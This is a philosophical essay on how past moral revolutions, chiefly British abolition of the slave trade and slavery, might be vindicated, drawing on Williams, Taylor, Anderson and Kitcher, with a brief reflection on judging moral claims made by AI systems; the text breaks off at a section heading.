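# Past moral revolutions as a test for moral claims made by AI

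## What it means for a moral change to be vindicated

A moral revolution is a large and fairly rapid change in what a society permits, forbids or honours. In the nineteenth century, Britain and the United States abolished chattel slavery, the ownership of people as movable property. In the twentieth century, many countries gave women legal and political rights that only men had held. People have also widened the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a society counts for their own sake, to include strangers, foreigners and, to some extent, animals. Most people now regard these changes as moral progress. Philosophers cite abolition more often than any other example (Albersmeier, 2022, *The Concept of Moral Progress*).

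People today usually not only approve of abolition but also credit the abolitionists with seeing something their contemporaries missed. But those who now make this judgment grew up in societies that the abolitionists' side had shaped, where schools, churches and laws taught them that slavery is wrong. Had the slaveholders won, their descendants would probably have learned something else and felt just as sure of it. Today's wide approval of abolition is therefore not enough to show whether the change corrected an error or merely prevailed.

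To vindicate a moral change is to show, on grounds other than the approval of the side that won, that it corrected an error or improved on what came before. Vindication differs from progress roughly as proof differs from truth, because a change might be progress even if nobody could show that it was.

### What a moral discovery could be

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks. For a realist, the abolitionists could have discovered that slavery was wrong, in nearly the ordinary sense of "discovered". Slavery was wrong in 1700, many people believed otherwise, and their successors came to believe the truth. The philosopher Philip Kitcher calls this the discovery view, on which moral progress consists in replacing moral beliefs with truer ones, and he rejects it.

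Some realists use this history to argue for their view. Michael Huemer, as Albersmeier reports, argues that many societies have moved toward liberal values over a long period, and that the best explanation is that societies approach the moral truth over time. This is a better argument than one from agreement alone, because people can agree for many reasons, but here they once disagreed, or agreed on the opposite, and then moved in the same direction.

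Anti-realists deny that there are independent moral facts. Jesse Prinz holds that moral judgments are true only relative to people's emotional dispositions. He thinks the present looks better than the past because people hold their present values and have dropped the old ones. Albersmeier quotes him as calling this progress only in an "empty backward-looking sense". Prinz does allow comparisons by standards that are not themselves moral, such as consistency, stability and fit with the facts. An anti-realist can therefore still say that abolitionists may have discovered that some claim about the people they wanted to free was false, or that slavery conflicted with the slaveholders' own principles, even if there was no further moral fact to discover.

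The dispute over moral realism is hard to settle because philosophers disagree even about what realism is. Some require only that certain moral judgments be true, while others add that the truth must hold whatever any actual or imagined judge would say. Even if there are moral truths, people still need some way of telling whether a given change moved toward them or away from them.

### The circularity objection

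We need a standard to judge whether a moral change was an improvement. The most obvious standards, such as equal worth and personal freedom, are among the values that the great moral changes established. Calling those changes progress therefore seems to presuppose the values that won, and a defender of the old order who never accepted those values would have no reason to agree. There are also political objections. In *On Progress*, Wilkinson (2025) gives five reasons why political theorists turned away from the idea of progress, including its Eurocentrism, and notes that people have invoked the perfectibility of mankind to justify colonial rule, genocide and eugenics.

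One recent attempt to avoid the circle judges a change by how it happens instead of where it ends up. In *Précis*, a summary of her book *Progress and Regression*, Jaeggi (2025) treats progress as solving problems and learning from experience, with no goal set in advance. A society regresses when something blocks it from learning. If this works, a critic can call the end of slavery progress without first assuming the abolitionists' values.

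Fuerstein (2025), in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, argues that Jaeggi's account of moral progress as learning fails to avoid assuming which moral beliefs are correct. A student learns biology when she comes to hold beliefs that scientists judge true on the best evidence. The growth of women's rights in the twentieth century looks like learning only to someone who already believes that women were entitled to those rights. Jaeggi also describes progress as expanding understanding and correcting self-deception. Fuerstein replies that falsehoods can expand a worldview as easily as truths, and that nobody can identify a deception without some idea of how things are.

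Fuerstein's hardest example is immigration. Supporters of Donald Trump, or of the German party AfD, can say that experience has taught them that mass immigration failed. Fuerstein thinks they are dangerously wrong and would call their view a kind of unlearning. But he would defend that label by pointing to what he regards as the view's factual and moral errors, so his judgment of how they reached the view depends on his judgment of the view itself. Better information would not always end such a dispute, because a person can accept that no set of gender roles is natural and still think it better to live in a society with traditional ones.

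This leads Fuerstein to a dilemma that he suspects holds for theories of progress in general. A theory must include some liberal values to classify cases like women's equality clearly, but it will then also rank societies by those values, and the ranking will tend to favour Western ones. Leaving the values out avoids the ranking, but then women's equality no longer clearly counts as progress under the theory. With many caveats, he leans toward keeping the values and accepting the uncomfortable comparisons, a position he calls "weak hegemony".

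The argument is convincing against any account based on process alone, but it does not show that every usable standard belongs only to the winners. If both sides of a moral dispute shared a standard, judging the change by it would not be circular. Whether they did is partly a historical question.

### What the losers could have recognised

In *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (2000) calls the explanation of a change "vindicatory" when the later outlook makes sense of itself, the earlier outlook and the passage between them in terms that give people who hold either outlook reason to see the change as an improvement. The definition isn't limited to science, but the standard examples come from natural science, where a later theory explains the observations that had supported the earlier one and can often treat the earlier theory as a special case of itself.

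Williams doubts that liberalism has a history of this sort. Liberal ideas of equality and equal rights replaced the hierarchical ideas of the *ancien régime*, the old political order of Europe. But to have won an argument, their defenders would have needed to share some aim with their opponents, such as reason or freedom, that liberal ideas could be seen to serve better. He sees little reason to think that the two sides shared one, at least until late in the process, because the ideas of reason and freedom were themselves changing. Scientists in a crisis agree that they lack an explanation, but the people caught up in the crises of confidence and legitimacy that brought down the old order had no such agreement about what was missing.

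Without a vindicatory history, a liberal can still say that the old order was wrong. But according to Williams, this means only that the old outlook fails by arguments designed to make such outlooks fail. He wonders whether "a tune as thin as this is worth whistling". In *Does Philosophy Have a Vindicatory History?*, Queloz (2017) develops the idea of a vindicatory history by distinguishing three kinds of history. In a history of discovery, people come to grasp a fact that held independently of their minds. In a history of progress, the later view gets something right by the earlier view's standards. In a history of change, the break between the two views is too deep for either description.

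This conclusion did not trouble Williams, because he thought the wish for a vindicatory history was an illusion borrowed from science, as if people chose their outlook from among all possible ones. In his view, the same history formed liberals and their liberalism, so they can accept liberalism as theirs without further proof. That may be a reasonable attitude toward convictions people already have, but it does not help them decide whether to adopt a new one.

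Charles Taylor, a Canadian philosopher, sets a lower standard in *Explanation and Practical Reason*. He thinks people despair of moral argument because they expect it to start from first principles that anyone would have to accept. Actual moral argument, he says, is mostly *ad hominem*, meaning that it starts from something the other person already accepts or could not clearly disown. It is also comparative. To defend a move from view X to view Y, it is enough to explain the move as a gain in understanding, provided that no equally plausible account makes the move from Y back to X a gain. View Y may still turn out to be mistaken, and a third view may replace it.

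Sometimes a new view prevails because it explains the old one's failures. Aristotelian physicists believed that nothing moves without a mover, and they could not say what kept a cannonball going after it left the muzzle. In theories based on inertia, continued motion needs no cause. This removed the puzzle and showed why the earlier physicists had been stuck.

In other cases the old view cannot account for the new one's success. Earlier scientists sought a meaningful order in the cosmos and did not regard technical control as a test of knowledge. Their view also implied that practical tinkering would never produce exact and universal laws. The older science could not explain how the new physics produced such laws, while the new physics had no comparable difficulty with the older science. Taylor finds a moral parallel in a gruesome public execution of the mid-eighteenth century that Michel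 Foucault described. People at the time thought pain mattered, but they also thought that a terrible crime had upset an order joining society to the cosmos, and that only a terrible punishment could restore it. Once belief in that order collapsed, there was much less to outweigh their concern about suffering. Taylor adds that other causes were also at work.

Other arguments concern only the step from the old view to the new one. Taylor imagines a boy, Pete, who screams at his parents and bullies the younger children because he feels, without having put it into words, that the eldest is owed more. Once he notices this assumption, he drops it. Pete trusts his new view because he reached it by clearing up a confusion.

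This last form is the weakest against the circularity objection. "Confusion" is Pete's later description of his earlier state, and a person who has joined a sect may say much the same about his earlier life. Taylor's safeguard is that Pete would never have endorsed the principle if someone had stated it to him openly. An outsider can use that safeguard only with good evidence of what the person would have said before the change. The other two forms are stronger, since each depends on something that the losing side had to acknowledge. Even so, a relativist could accept that people change their views more easily in one direction than in the other but deny that this makes the resulting view better. Taylor concedes that "relativism still has something going for it" where cultures are very different, and he gives Aztec human sacrifice as an example.

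Williams and Taylor disagree less than they seem to. Williams finds little that defenders of the old order agreed on with their critics, while Taylor looks for what those defenders could not deny once it was put to them, and finds more. On Taylor's account, opponents of women's equality came to argue that women, as human beings, have a claim to the same status, but that unfortunately the order of things or some natural weakness stood in the way. By then they had granted the main premise and were defending an exception. Such a debate can also meet Williams's condition, because he allowed that the parties might come to share an aim late in the process. His doubts are strongest about the whole transition from the old order to the modern one, and a single reform within it may be easier to vindicate.

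### Seven marks of vindication

A mark of vindication is a feature of a moral change that people offer as evidence that the change was a correction. The following list combines marks that several authors discuss separately. Many of these marks appear in Taylor's remarks on the status of women.

1. *Corrected facts.* Factual claims that supported the old practice proved false by standards its defenders accepted.
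2. *Tested forecasts.* Each side predicted what would follow from reform, and experience put the predictions to the test. Taylor says of arguments from women's unequal endowment that trying it out proved them wrong.
3. *Consistency.* The new claim follows from convictions its opponents already hold, because no relevant difference separates the cases.
4. *Testimony of the affected.* Those who lived under the practice, once free to speak, reject it.
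5. *One-way change.* People who change sides can explain the error of the old view, and few who understand both views go back.
6. *Independent convergence.* People or societies that did not copy one another reach the same conclusion.
7. *Resistance to rival explanation.* Interest, power or fashion does not fully explain why people accepted the claim.

The circularity objection is weakest against corrected facts and tested forecasts, because the standards for judging them are mostly not moral ones. Even so, a false factual claim matters only to someone who thought the practice needed its support. The objection is stronger against the testimony of the people affected. Fuerstein observes that liberals treat a group's considered judgment that it is miserable as a reason to change the social order, unless there is reason to think the group is deluded. A traditionalist answers that the group should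 adapt to the order. Anyone who gives weight to the testimony has already sided with the liberals, if only modestly.

Independent convergence is also hard to establish, because converts who learn a doctrine from a missionary have not reached it independently. Taylor notes that doctrines calling for greater respect for individuals have often spread without conquest, as Buddhism did in India and Islam in Indonesia. This counts against the suspicion that they spread by force alone. But Taylor grants that a doctrine's appeal does not by itself show that reason had any part in its success.

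Someone who doubts an AI system's arithmetic can redo the sum, but if the system concludes that a practice nearly everyone accepts is seriously wrong, there is no agreed set of correct answers to check it against. Judging the claim by present opinion would automatically reject it, and the same method would have rejected the claims of the early abolitionists in their own day. The fact that a system condemns slavery doesn't prove much either, since it learned from texts written largely after abolition had won. In condemning an accepted practice, a system might have noticed something that people have missed, or it might have made a mistake, and people hearing the claim for the first time might be unable to tell which.

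## The end of British slavery and what brought it about

### Early critics of slavery

In 379 Gregory, the bishop of Nyssa in what is now Turkey, preached a sermon condemning the speaker in Ecclesiastes for owning slaves. *The Unimagined Good* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts his argument that nobody could have the standing to buy or sell human beings, because they bear the likeness of God. Gregory also argued that God had freed humanity from sin and would not himself reduce it to slavery, so a slaveholder claimed a power greater than God's. In *The ‘Whole Humanity’* (2009), the theologian David Bentley Hart writes that he knows of no other surviving ancient text, Christian, Jewish or pagan, that condemns slavery so fiercely.

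No movement followed the sermon, and the church did not change its teaching. A generation later Augustine, a far more influential bishop, treated slavery as a consequence of sin and part of the divine order. Scholars disagree about how seriously Gregory meant the sermon. Huffmaster (2019) notes that he never called for abolition or clearly told his listeners to free their slaves, and that some scholars think he owned slaves himself.

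Even if he did, his argument is no weaker. It started from a belief that Christian slaveholders also held, and continued to hold for the next fourteen centuries. A sound moral claim can therefore go unaccepted for a very long time, and near-universal rejection is poor evidence against a claim. Being ignored is not evidence for a claim either, since people in the fourth century made many moral claims that nobody took up, and most readers know about Gregory's only because abolition later won.

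In 1688 four German and Dutch settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery to their fellow Quakers, a Protestant group with no ordained clergy. They appealed to the rule that people should treat others as they would like to be treated. The local meeting found the matter too weighty to decide and referred it to higher meetings, and the yearly meeting declined to rule. Other Quakers, among them John Woolman, continued to argue against slavery. In 1758 the yearly meeting in Philadelphia began to discipline members who traded in slaves, and in 1776 it forbade members to own them.

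Other Christians were slower to act. The English minister Richard Baxter called slave traders "fitter to be called devils than Christians", and the Puritan Samuel Sewall published an antislavery tract in Boston in 1700. But in the early eighteenth century, according to Cambridge Papers' *The abolition of the slave trade*, most Christians took slavery for granted. The evangelist George Whitefield objected to American slaveholders' cruelty, yet owned more than fifty slaves in Georgia.

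In 1772 an English court heard the case of James Somerset, an enslaved man whose master had brought him to England and then tried to ship him to Jamaica for sale. Lord Mansfield, the judge, held that English law gave the master no power to remove Somerset from the country by force. The ruling did not establish that any slave who reached England became free, though many people took it to mean that, and it did not apply to slavery in the colonies.

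*Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) finds that by the middle of the eighteenth century, most Britons thought slavery was immoral because it violated all men's right to liberty. But before the early 1780s, no significant group in Britain wanted the government to do anything about it.

### The campaign and the two Acts

In 1787 a small committee in London, most of them Quakers, began a campaign to end the British slave trade. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, traces the timing to conditions that arose from the American Revolution. The campaign spread quickly through pamphlets, poems and sermons, and local groups sent petitions to Parliament. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes a boycott of sugar from slave plantations that brought together people of different classes and churches. Then the French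 Revolution set off a conservative backlash in Britain, and the movement stalled.

Between 1791 and 1805, Parliament rejected several motions against the slave trade. In 1806 it stopped British traders from supplying slaves to recently captured colonies, and in 1807 it banned the British trade altogether. By then, British ships had carried about three million captives to the Americas.

The Act of 1807 did not free anyone already enslaved in the colonies. Abolitionists hoped that planters would treat their slaves better once they could no longer buy new ones, but conditions did not improve. Between 1807 and 1834 the enslaved population fell by 10.8 per cent in Jamaica and by 25.3 per cent in the newer sugar colonies, according to a review essay in The New York Review of Books. In the United States, which had also banned the import of slaves, the enslaved population was growing. Abolitionists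 concluded that the planters were killing people through hunger and overwork, and in the 1820s the abolitionists turned against slavery itself.

Their leaders still wanted a gradual end. According to Marques's (2003) review of Seymour Drescher's *The Mighty Experiment*, they thought it madness to free people at once, without first teaching them habits of work and religion. A large revolt in Jamaica in 1831 broke the deadlock. In 1833 almost 1.5 million people signed petitions for emancipation, and one roll of paper nearly half a mile long held the signatures of 187,000 women. Signatures for immediate emancipation outnumbered those against it by more than 250 to one.

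Parliament passed the emancipation Act that year, and it covered about 780,000 people. Their owners received £20 million in compensation, while the freed people received nothing and had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices". The apprenticeships were due to last until 1840, but a further campaign ended them in 1838.

### The explanation from economic interest

If slavery ended because it was no longer profitable, its end would be little evidence of whether the abolitionists were right. Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, gave roughly this economic explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He held that the sugar colonies declined irreversibly after the American War of Independence. Their soil was exhausted, their planters were in debt, and they survived on protected access to the British market, where they sent more sugar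 than it could absorb. British industry meanwhile wanted wider markets and freer trade. Williams admired the abolitionists' propaganda but thought that "Overproduction in 1807 demanded abolition". He thought emancipation in 1833 had the same cause.

The theory places the decline before the Act of 1807. Seymour Drescher, an American historian, checked this in *Econocide* (1977) with the same trade statistics that Williams had used. He found that West Indian trade with Britain had risen sharply between the early 1780s and the end of the century. Its share of British overseas trade peaked at 21 per cent in the years 1803 to 1807. Britain had also captured rival colonies with land to spare, and a slave revolution had destroyed the sugar industry of Britain's largest competitor, Saint-Domingue (now Haiti). On economic grounds alone, British leaders had good reason to expand slavery. The decline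 came only after 1820, and Drescher argued that the ban on the slave trade had caused it.

Kaufmann and Pape report that historians now regard the decline thesis as discredited. The more cautious review in The New York Review of Books credits Drescher with undercutting a vital part of the thesis, but adds that neither he nor his supporters explained why so many people at the time believed the islands were in decline. This omission matters because people act on what they believe about their interests, even when they are wrong. The economic explanation is somewhat stronger for 1833, because the decline was real by then. Even so, the British colonies exported more sugar than Cuba and Brazil combined until 1834.

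After 1807 the Royal Navy also tried to stop other countries' slave ships, and Britain pressed, bribed and sometimes coerced other governments into giving up the trade. Cuba, the last large importer, did not enforce its ban until 1867. About 5,000 Britons died in the effort, mostly from disease. The table gives Kaufmann and Pape's estimate of the campaign's yearly economic cost to Britain from 1808 to 1867.

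| Source of loss | Share of national income per year (%) |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs of suppression | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Lost slave trading, and lost sales of goods to slavers | 0.55 |
| Fall in exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Fall in exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |
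| Total as published | 1.78 |

The listed items add up to 1.95 per cent, and the gap between that and the stated total equals the entry for exports to West Africa, perhaps because that entry overlaps with another. The government's own expenses and lost revenue come to only 0.22 per cent. Most of the rest is business that Britain would have done if it had kept trading in slaves, so the total depends on a guess about how much that would have been. But the estimate would have to be far too high for the policy to look profitable. For comparison, untied development aid from rich countries averaged 0.23 per cent of their national product between 1975 and 1996.

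Many Britons knew that abolition would cost them money. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789 and said they expected to lose exports to Africa if it ended. In 1806 voters in Liverpool, the centre of the trade, replaced a member of Parliament famous for defending the West India interest with a supporter of abolition. The patrols off West Africa later became controversial because they were expensive, and some members of Parliament tried to end them. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports a study of those votes by Gwee and Tan, who found that ideology, meaning principled opposition to the slave trade, best explained support for the patrols.

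David Eltis, an economic historian, leaves room for a subtler explanation based on economic interest. He agrees that abolition cost Britain a great deal, but points out that employers in an industrialising country had begun to want workers who would respond to wages and spend them on goods. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries respectable writers had proposed enslaving British beggars, but by 1800 that kind of compulsion had begun to look backward. On this view, economic change could have made abolition seem obviously right even if nobody profited from it. Trade figures cannot refute this explanation, because it concerns what people found plausible and not what they gained. One fact against it is that the British learned after 1838 that sugar cost more to grow with free labour than with slave labour, yet continued to oppose slavery.

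Kaufmann and Pape's explanation is political and religious. The core of the movement came from Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the established Church of England. They saw the planters, the aristocracy and the Church as a single corrupt system for which God would punish the nation. Many of them cared more about saving England than about the equal dignity of Africans. The three largest Dissenting groups made up only about 3.5 per cent of adults in 1807 and about 6 per cent by the mid-1830s, but Dissenters succeeded because the main parties needed their support. In 1807 the ruling elite wanted to repair its reputation. In 1832 Dissenters gave the Whig party its winning margin and could then insist on emancipation.

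This account explains the Acts better than it explains the belief behind them. Without such luck in Parliament, Britain might have kept its slaves for decades longer, even though most Britons already thought slavery wrong. But the account also weakens the case for seeing abolition as a moral insight, because it traces much of the willingness to pay to fear of divine punishment and hostility to a rival class. Those motives would have been no more reliable guides to what is right than the planters' love of money, though they happened to favour a claim that also had independent arguments behind it.

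### The free-labour forecast

Abolitionists argued that slavery violated the rights of the enslaved. They also argued that emancipation would be good for the colonies, because freed people would work better than slaves. This second argument drew on Adam Smith's claim in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that free workers cost their employers less in the end than slaves do.

In *The Mighty Experiment* (2002), Drescher argues that even supporters of abolition often doubted the forecast that free workers would outproduce slaves. Smith never clearly said that planters would earn more by freeing their slaves. Leading economists after him, including David Ricardo and Thomas Malthus, said little on the point or hurt the abolitionists' case when they spoke. Marques, in his review, thinks Drescher makes too much of these silences, since people may also leave unsaid what they consider obvious. The apprenticeship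 scheme is better evidence of doubt, because a Parliament confident in the forecast had little reason to keep freed people at forced labour for several more years.

Two earlier trials had gone badly. The free Black settlement founded in Sierra Leone in 1787 had failed economically, and Haiti, the world's largest sugar exporter under French rule, exported almost no sugar some decades after its revolution. Abolitionists blamed the Sierra Leone failure on war and nearby slave trading. Edward Stanley, a leading promoter of emancipation, said that "Haiti had proved nothing at all", because the experiment there had taken place outside European control. These replies may have been reasonable, but they meant that neither of the available tests could count against the forecast.

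Emancipation in the British colonies went fairly well at first. The freed people did not turn to violence, their living standards rose, and sugar output fell only slightly while prices in London went up. After 1838 the estates did badly. In colonies with unused land, many freed people left to farm for themselves, and planters had to pay more to keep workers. Free labour proved more expensive for the estates than slavery had been, as RealClearBooks' *On the British Slave Trade, Abolitionism, and Amnesia* (2019) also reports. Planters brought in indentured workers from Africa and Asia, bound by contract for a set number of years, but could not restore their earlier advantage.

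British West Indian sugar production fell by nearly a quarter in the first 35 years after the ban on the slave trade, while production in competing slave economies rose by more than 210 per cent. Britain's share of world sugar output fell from 55 per cent in 1805 to 15 per cent by 1850. These figures do not isolate the effect of free labour, because the fall began while slavery was still legal in the British colonies and because Cuba and Brazil kept importing captives. Still, they offer no evidence that freed workers outproduced slaves. Import duties shielded the colonies' sugar from cheaper slave-grown sugar, costing British consumers at least £5 million a year, until Parliament voted in 1846 to equalise the duties. In 1853 the Westminster Review was still discussing Jamaica's distress after what it called England's "great philanthropic experiment".

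Yet few people in Britain concluded that emancipation had been a moral mistake. The simplest reason is that the moral claim had never depended on the forecast, which was meant to persuade people who worried about the cost. Granville Sharp, who had taken up Somerset's case, wrote that "no gains, however great", could compete with essential human rights. Someone who believed that in 1833 had no reason to change their mind when sugar became more expensive.

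A second reason is that output fell because the freed people left the estates. They preferred a small farm of their own to plantation work, and for the first time they could choose. Their departure suggests that the high output of the slave estates had depended on forcing people to work in conditions they would have refused if they could. Counting the result as a failure assumes that sugar exports are the right measure of success, which a freed family growing its own food had little reason to accept.

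The verdict may also have survived because Britain had already committed itself and had come to take pride in its stand. Drescher himself allows that emancipation might have been irreversible whatever happened. Foreign slaveholders drew the opposite lesson, and according to Marques, Britain's method of emancipation became a model to avoid. The forecast's failure therefore did some damage, though mostly where people were still deciding. For the mark of tested forecasts, this means that a prediction tests a moral claim only if the claim depends on it. It helps to settle whether it does before the result is in, because otherwise supporters can say afterwards that a failed forecast was never essential.

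### Whether argument was enough

Gregory's argument was available for centuries, and most Britons apparently accepted its conclusion for a generation before they acted on it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson offers an explanation in the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018). In her view, the principles of right and wrong are those that everyone could accept together, so finding them requires knowing what other people can accept. The powerful are badly placed to know this, because they make rules that suit them and the people who suffer under those rules can seldom object. The powerful therefore come to believe that the arrangement is acceptable to everyone, and many slaveholders sincerely thought they were doing right.

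Anderson thinks that more careful reflection does not remove this bias. Her example is the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet, who argued in the eighteenth century that both women and slaves were being denied their rights. He wanted women to have equal rights at once, but he proposed a gradual emancipation that would have kept most slaves in slavery for decades, because he worried about the economy and the slaveholders' fortunes. Anderson attributes the difference to bias.

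Anderson argues that such bias is corrected by contention, the practices through which people complain about the rules, demand new ones and disrupt the ordinary working of the old. She thinks contention does a similar job in moral inquiry to a precaution used in drug trials, where researchers hide from patients and doctors who is getting the real drug so that hope does not distort the results. Contention does not guarantee a true conclusion, but it justifies more confidence than the powerful could reach by reasoning alone.

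Her best evidence comes from the United States, where slaveholders wrote at length that slaves were happier and better cared for than wage workers in the North. But slaves kept escaping to the North, and free workers did not go south and ask to be enslaved. This bears on the circularity objection, that testimony counts only for someone who already shares the liberals' respect for it. The slaveholders had made the slaves' contentment part of their defence of slavery, so escapes counted against them by a standard they had chosen.

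In Britain, testimony also came from Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, bought his freedom, and published his life story in 1789, during the first campaign against the trade. Bretherton, in *Equiano*, regards his story as central to the movement. Readers could learn from it what captivity was like, and see that an African could write such a book, which many defenders of slavery would have denied. The change in John Newton, the slave-ship captain who later wrote "Amazing Grace", also fits Anderson's account. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, a summary of a lecture by Anderson, he was deeply religious but had no scruples about the trade, and looked back on it with horror only once the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge it seriously.

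Revolts are more ambiguous evidence. The Jamaican revolt of 1831 did more than any argument to make Parliament decide on emancipation, but on Drescher's account it did so by making its members fear for public safety in the colonies. Frightened people may give way without learning anything about right and wrong, and a violent movement with a bad cause can frighten them just as much. But a revolt does show that the people who risk their lives in it do not accept the rules they live under, so it can be good evidence that a practice is intolerable to its victims, even if those in power respond only out of fear.

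Anderson's argument is also too strong if it means that only resistance by the oppressed can correct the bias of the powerful. The Sheffield cutlers opposed the trade against their own interest, although slave revolts overseas did not threaten them, and legislators have protected young children, who cannot organise. A weaker version is better supported. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) compares what happened after slavery ended in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, and finds that freed people who contested the terms of their work won more freedom than many white abolitionists had planned for them. Those abolitionists were right about slavery but misjudged what its victims were owed.

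### The seven marks in 1750, 1807 and 1900

The table shows how fully abolition had each mark of vindication at three times: before the campaign, when Parliament banned the slave trade, and after 1888, when Brazil became the last country in the Americas to end slavery.

| Mark | 1750 | 1807 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected facts | Hardly | In part | Yes on slaves' contentment, no on race |
| Tested forecasts | No | Two discouraging trials | Mixed |
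| Consistency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testimony of the affected | Escapes and revolts, little in print | Yes | Yes |
| One-way change | Too few converts to judge | In Britain | Largely |
| Independent convergence | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Resistance to rival explanation | Too few supporters to judge | Good, but hard to show | Strong on profit, weaker on politics |

Appeals to consistency came first, while the correction of factual beliefs came much later and remained incomplete. The Germantown settlers needed to appeal only to a rule that their readers already professed, and by the middle of the eighteenth century most Britons believed in a general right to liberty. In 1900 many educated Europeans still believed in a natural hierarchy of races, so abolition had succeeded without defeating one of the main beliefs that had supported slavery, although race had mattered less in the British debate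 than in the American one.

In 1807, the evidence that moral change on slavery went only one way was mixed. Few people in Britain still defended slavery on principle, but France had abolished it in its colonies in 1794 and restored it in 1802. By 1900, countries had stopped restoring slavery after abolishing it.

It is not clear that different societies arrived at abolition independently. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Brown argued that people questioned slavery in many civilisations, but that a lasting movement to end it arose only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. If abolition had been bound to happen, one would expect several such movements to have started independently. The later abolitions provide little evidence of independent convergence, since Brazil and Cuba stopped importing slaves under British coercion. Gregory and the Quakers lived far apart in time, but they read the same scriptures,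 so their agreement is not clearly independent either.

An observer in 1750 could support abolition with an argument from shared beliefs and with the conduct of enslaved people who ran away or rebelled. Better evidence about forecasts, and free testimony from large numbers of former slaves, could come only after some government had acted. The evidence against the economic explanation took even longer. The trade figures for 1807 existed at the time, but Drescher did not publish his analysis of them until 170 years later.

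## Kitcher's account of abolition and the realist reply

On the discovery view, slavery was wrong all along and someone eventually noticed, so it should be possible to say how. Philip Kitcher rejects this view largely because he looked for such a moment in the history of abolition and didn't find one. He set out his alternative, pragmatic naturalism, in *The Ethical Project* (2011), and developed it into a method for settling moral questions in *Moral Progress* (2021).

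### Woolman and the bill of sale

Kitcher's main example is John Woolman, one of the Quakers who continued to argue against slavery after the Germantown protest. Woolman wrote in his journal that his employer asked him to draw up a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman. He felt uneasy but wrote the contract anyway, and was unhappy about it afterwards. Over the following weeks and months he thought about it, talked to other Quakers and argued with convinced defenders of slavery. He came out of these discussions opposed to slavery, and spent years travelling, preaching and writing against it.

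Kitcher (2012), in *Précis of The Ethical Project*, compares Woolman's change of mind about slavery with two scientific discoveries. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays when he saw a screen glow, and Gregor Mendel discovered genes by crossing pea plants and counting the offspring. In both cases we can trace how the thing discovered changed the discoverer's mind. We can't do this for Woolman. Thousands of his contemporaries did similar things every day, and nobody can plausibly explain how he detected the wrongness of slavery when they did not. His journal does not dwell on the cruelty of slavery or portray individual slaves. It mostly records his effort to work out what Christian duty required.

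Woolman could not tell from his unease alone whether it was a moral perception or a private quirk. People have all sorts of feelings about what they see, and he knew that his neighbours felt differently about slave sales. This is a problem for the reply that the unease was itself the discovery, even if, as some philosophers hold, a wrong act is one that tends to arouse a certain kind of reaction in people. Woolman had that reaction, but he described himself only as "afflicted in his mind", and became confident that slavery was wrong after long discussion with other people.

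Kitcher sees the same problem with theories that define wrongness by a test of reasoning, such as Immanuel Kant's test of whether a principle could consistently hold as a law for everyone. There is no evidence that Woolman used such a test. A looser appeal to treating everyone alike would not have settled the dispute, which was about whether slavery was a legitimate exception. Anyone whose test contradicts the judgment of a whole society also has reason to wonder whether it is the right test and whether they have applied it properly.

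Kitcher argues more generally that a notion of moral truth is useless without some account of how people grasp moral truths. In his view, no such account fits what the pioneers did, and the pioneers had every means of grasping moral truths that people today have. He concludes that we should stop explaining moral progress as the discovery of moral truths.

The historical evidence for this is thin. Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, note that Kitcher concedes much about Woolman's development remains unknown, and they find his reading of the journal somewhat strained. They also doubt the argument's rule that a belief is discredited if it can't be shown to have come from a reliable process. Few people can show this for their philosophical beliefs, so the rule would discredit many of Kitcher's own. He could weaken it so that a missing explanation counts against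 a belief only when nothing else supports it. Successful prediction would then support scientific beliefs, but it is unclear what would support philosophical beliefs without also supporting moral ones.

### Progress without a destination

Without moral truth, there seems to be moral change but no moral progress. Europeans reintroduced slavery in the New World and their descendants later abolished it, and without some standard neither step would count as better than the other. Kitcher (2022), in *A method for moral progress*, describes moral progress as "progress from rather than progress to". He takes this standard from technology, where engineers improved transport by solving the problems of the vehicles and roads they had, without a perfect system in view.

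On Kitcher's account, our ancestors lived in mixed groups, like chimpanzees and bonobos. They could do so because they had some capacity for what he calls psychological altruism, which means adjusting one's own wishes to those one perceives in others, without expecting a later reward. But this capacity was limited, so group members often ignored one another's wishes, and the group had to spend much of its time making peace. Kitcher calls these lapses altruism failures, and they were the first problem ethics had to solve. Once people could give themselves commands, they could agree on rules against these failures, and the earliest rules probably required sharing and forbade violence. The evidence does not show how ethics actually arose, so Kitcher offers this as a story of how it could have arisen without revelation or special insight.

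In this scheme, slavery was an enormous altruism failure, because slaveholders disregarded what the people they owned wanted. Most of Woolman's contemporaries denied that disregarding a slave's wishes was a failure at all. In Kitcher's view, Woolman's achievement was to reopen that question and keep other people talking about it.

The technology comparison is harder to apply when ethics has several functions. Rules for sharing encouraged people to divide their labour, which allowed them to develop talents and to want more from life than food and safety, but also created inequality. A change can therefore let some people do more while worsening the neglect of others. Kitcher proposes giving renewed weight to the original function, so that everyone has a serious and equal chance of a worthwhile life.

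That proposal depends partly on Kitcher's account of prehistory. He dates the beginning of ethics to about 50,000 years ago, but Braddock and Rosenberg argue that people must have followed norms much earlier, because language depends on a norm of telling the truth, and shared childcare and the teaching of toolmaking also required rules. If they are right, remedying altruism failures was only one of several early functions of ethics, so its age doesn't give it priority over the others. Even if Kitcher's dating is correct, age is not a strong reason to give a function priority. Someone who thinks that a great civilisation is worth some neglect of the poor need not change their mind on learning that hunter-gatherers shared their food.

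### The ideal conversation

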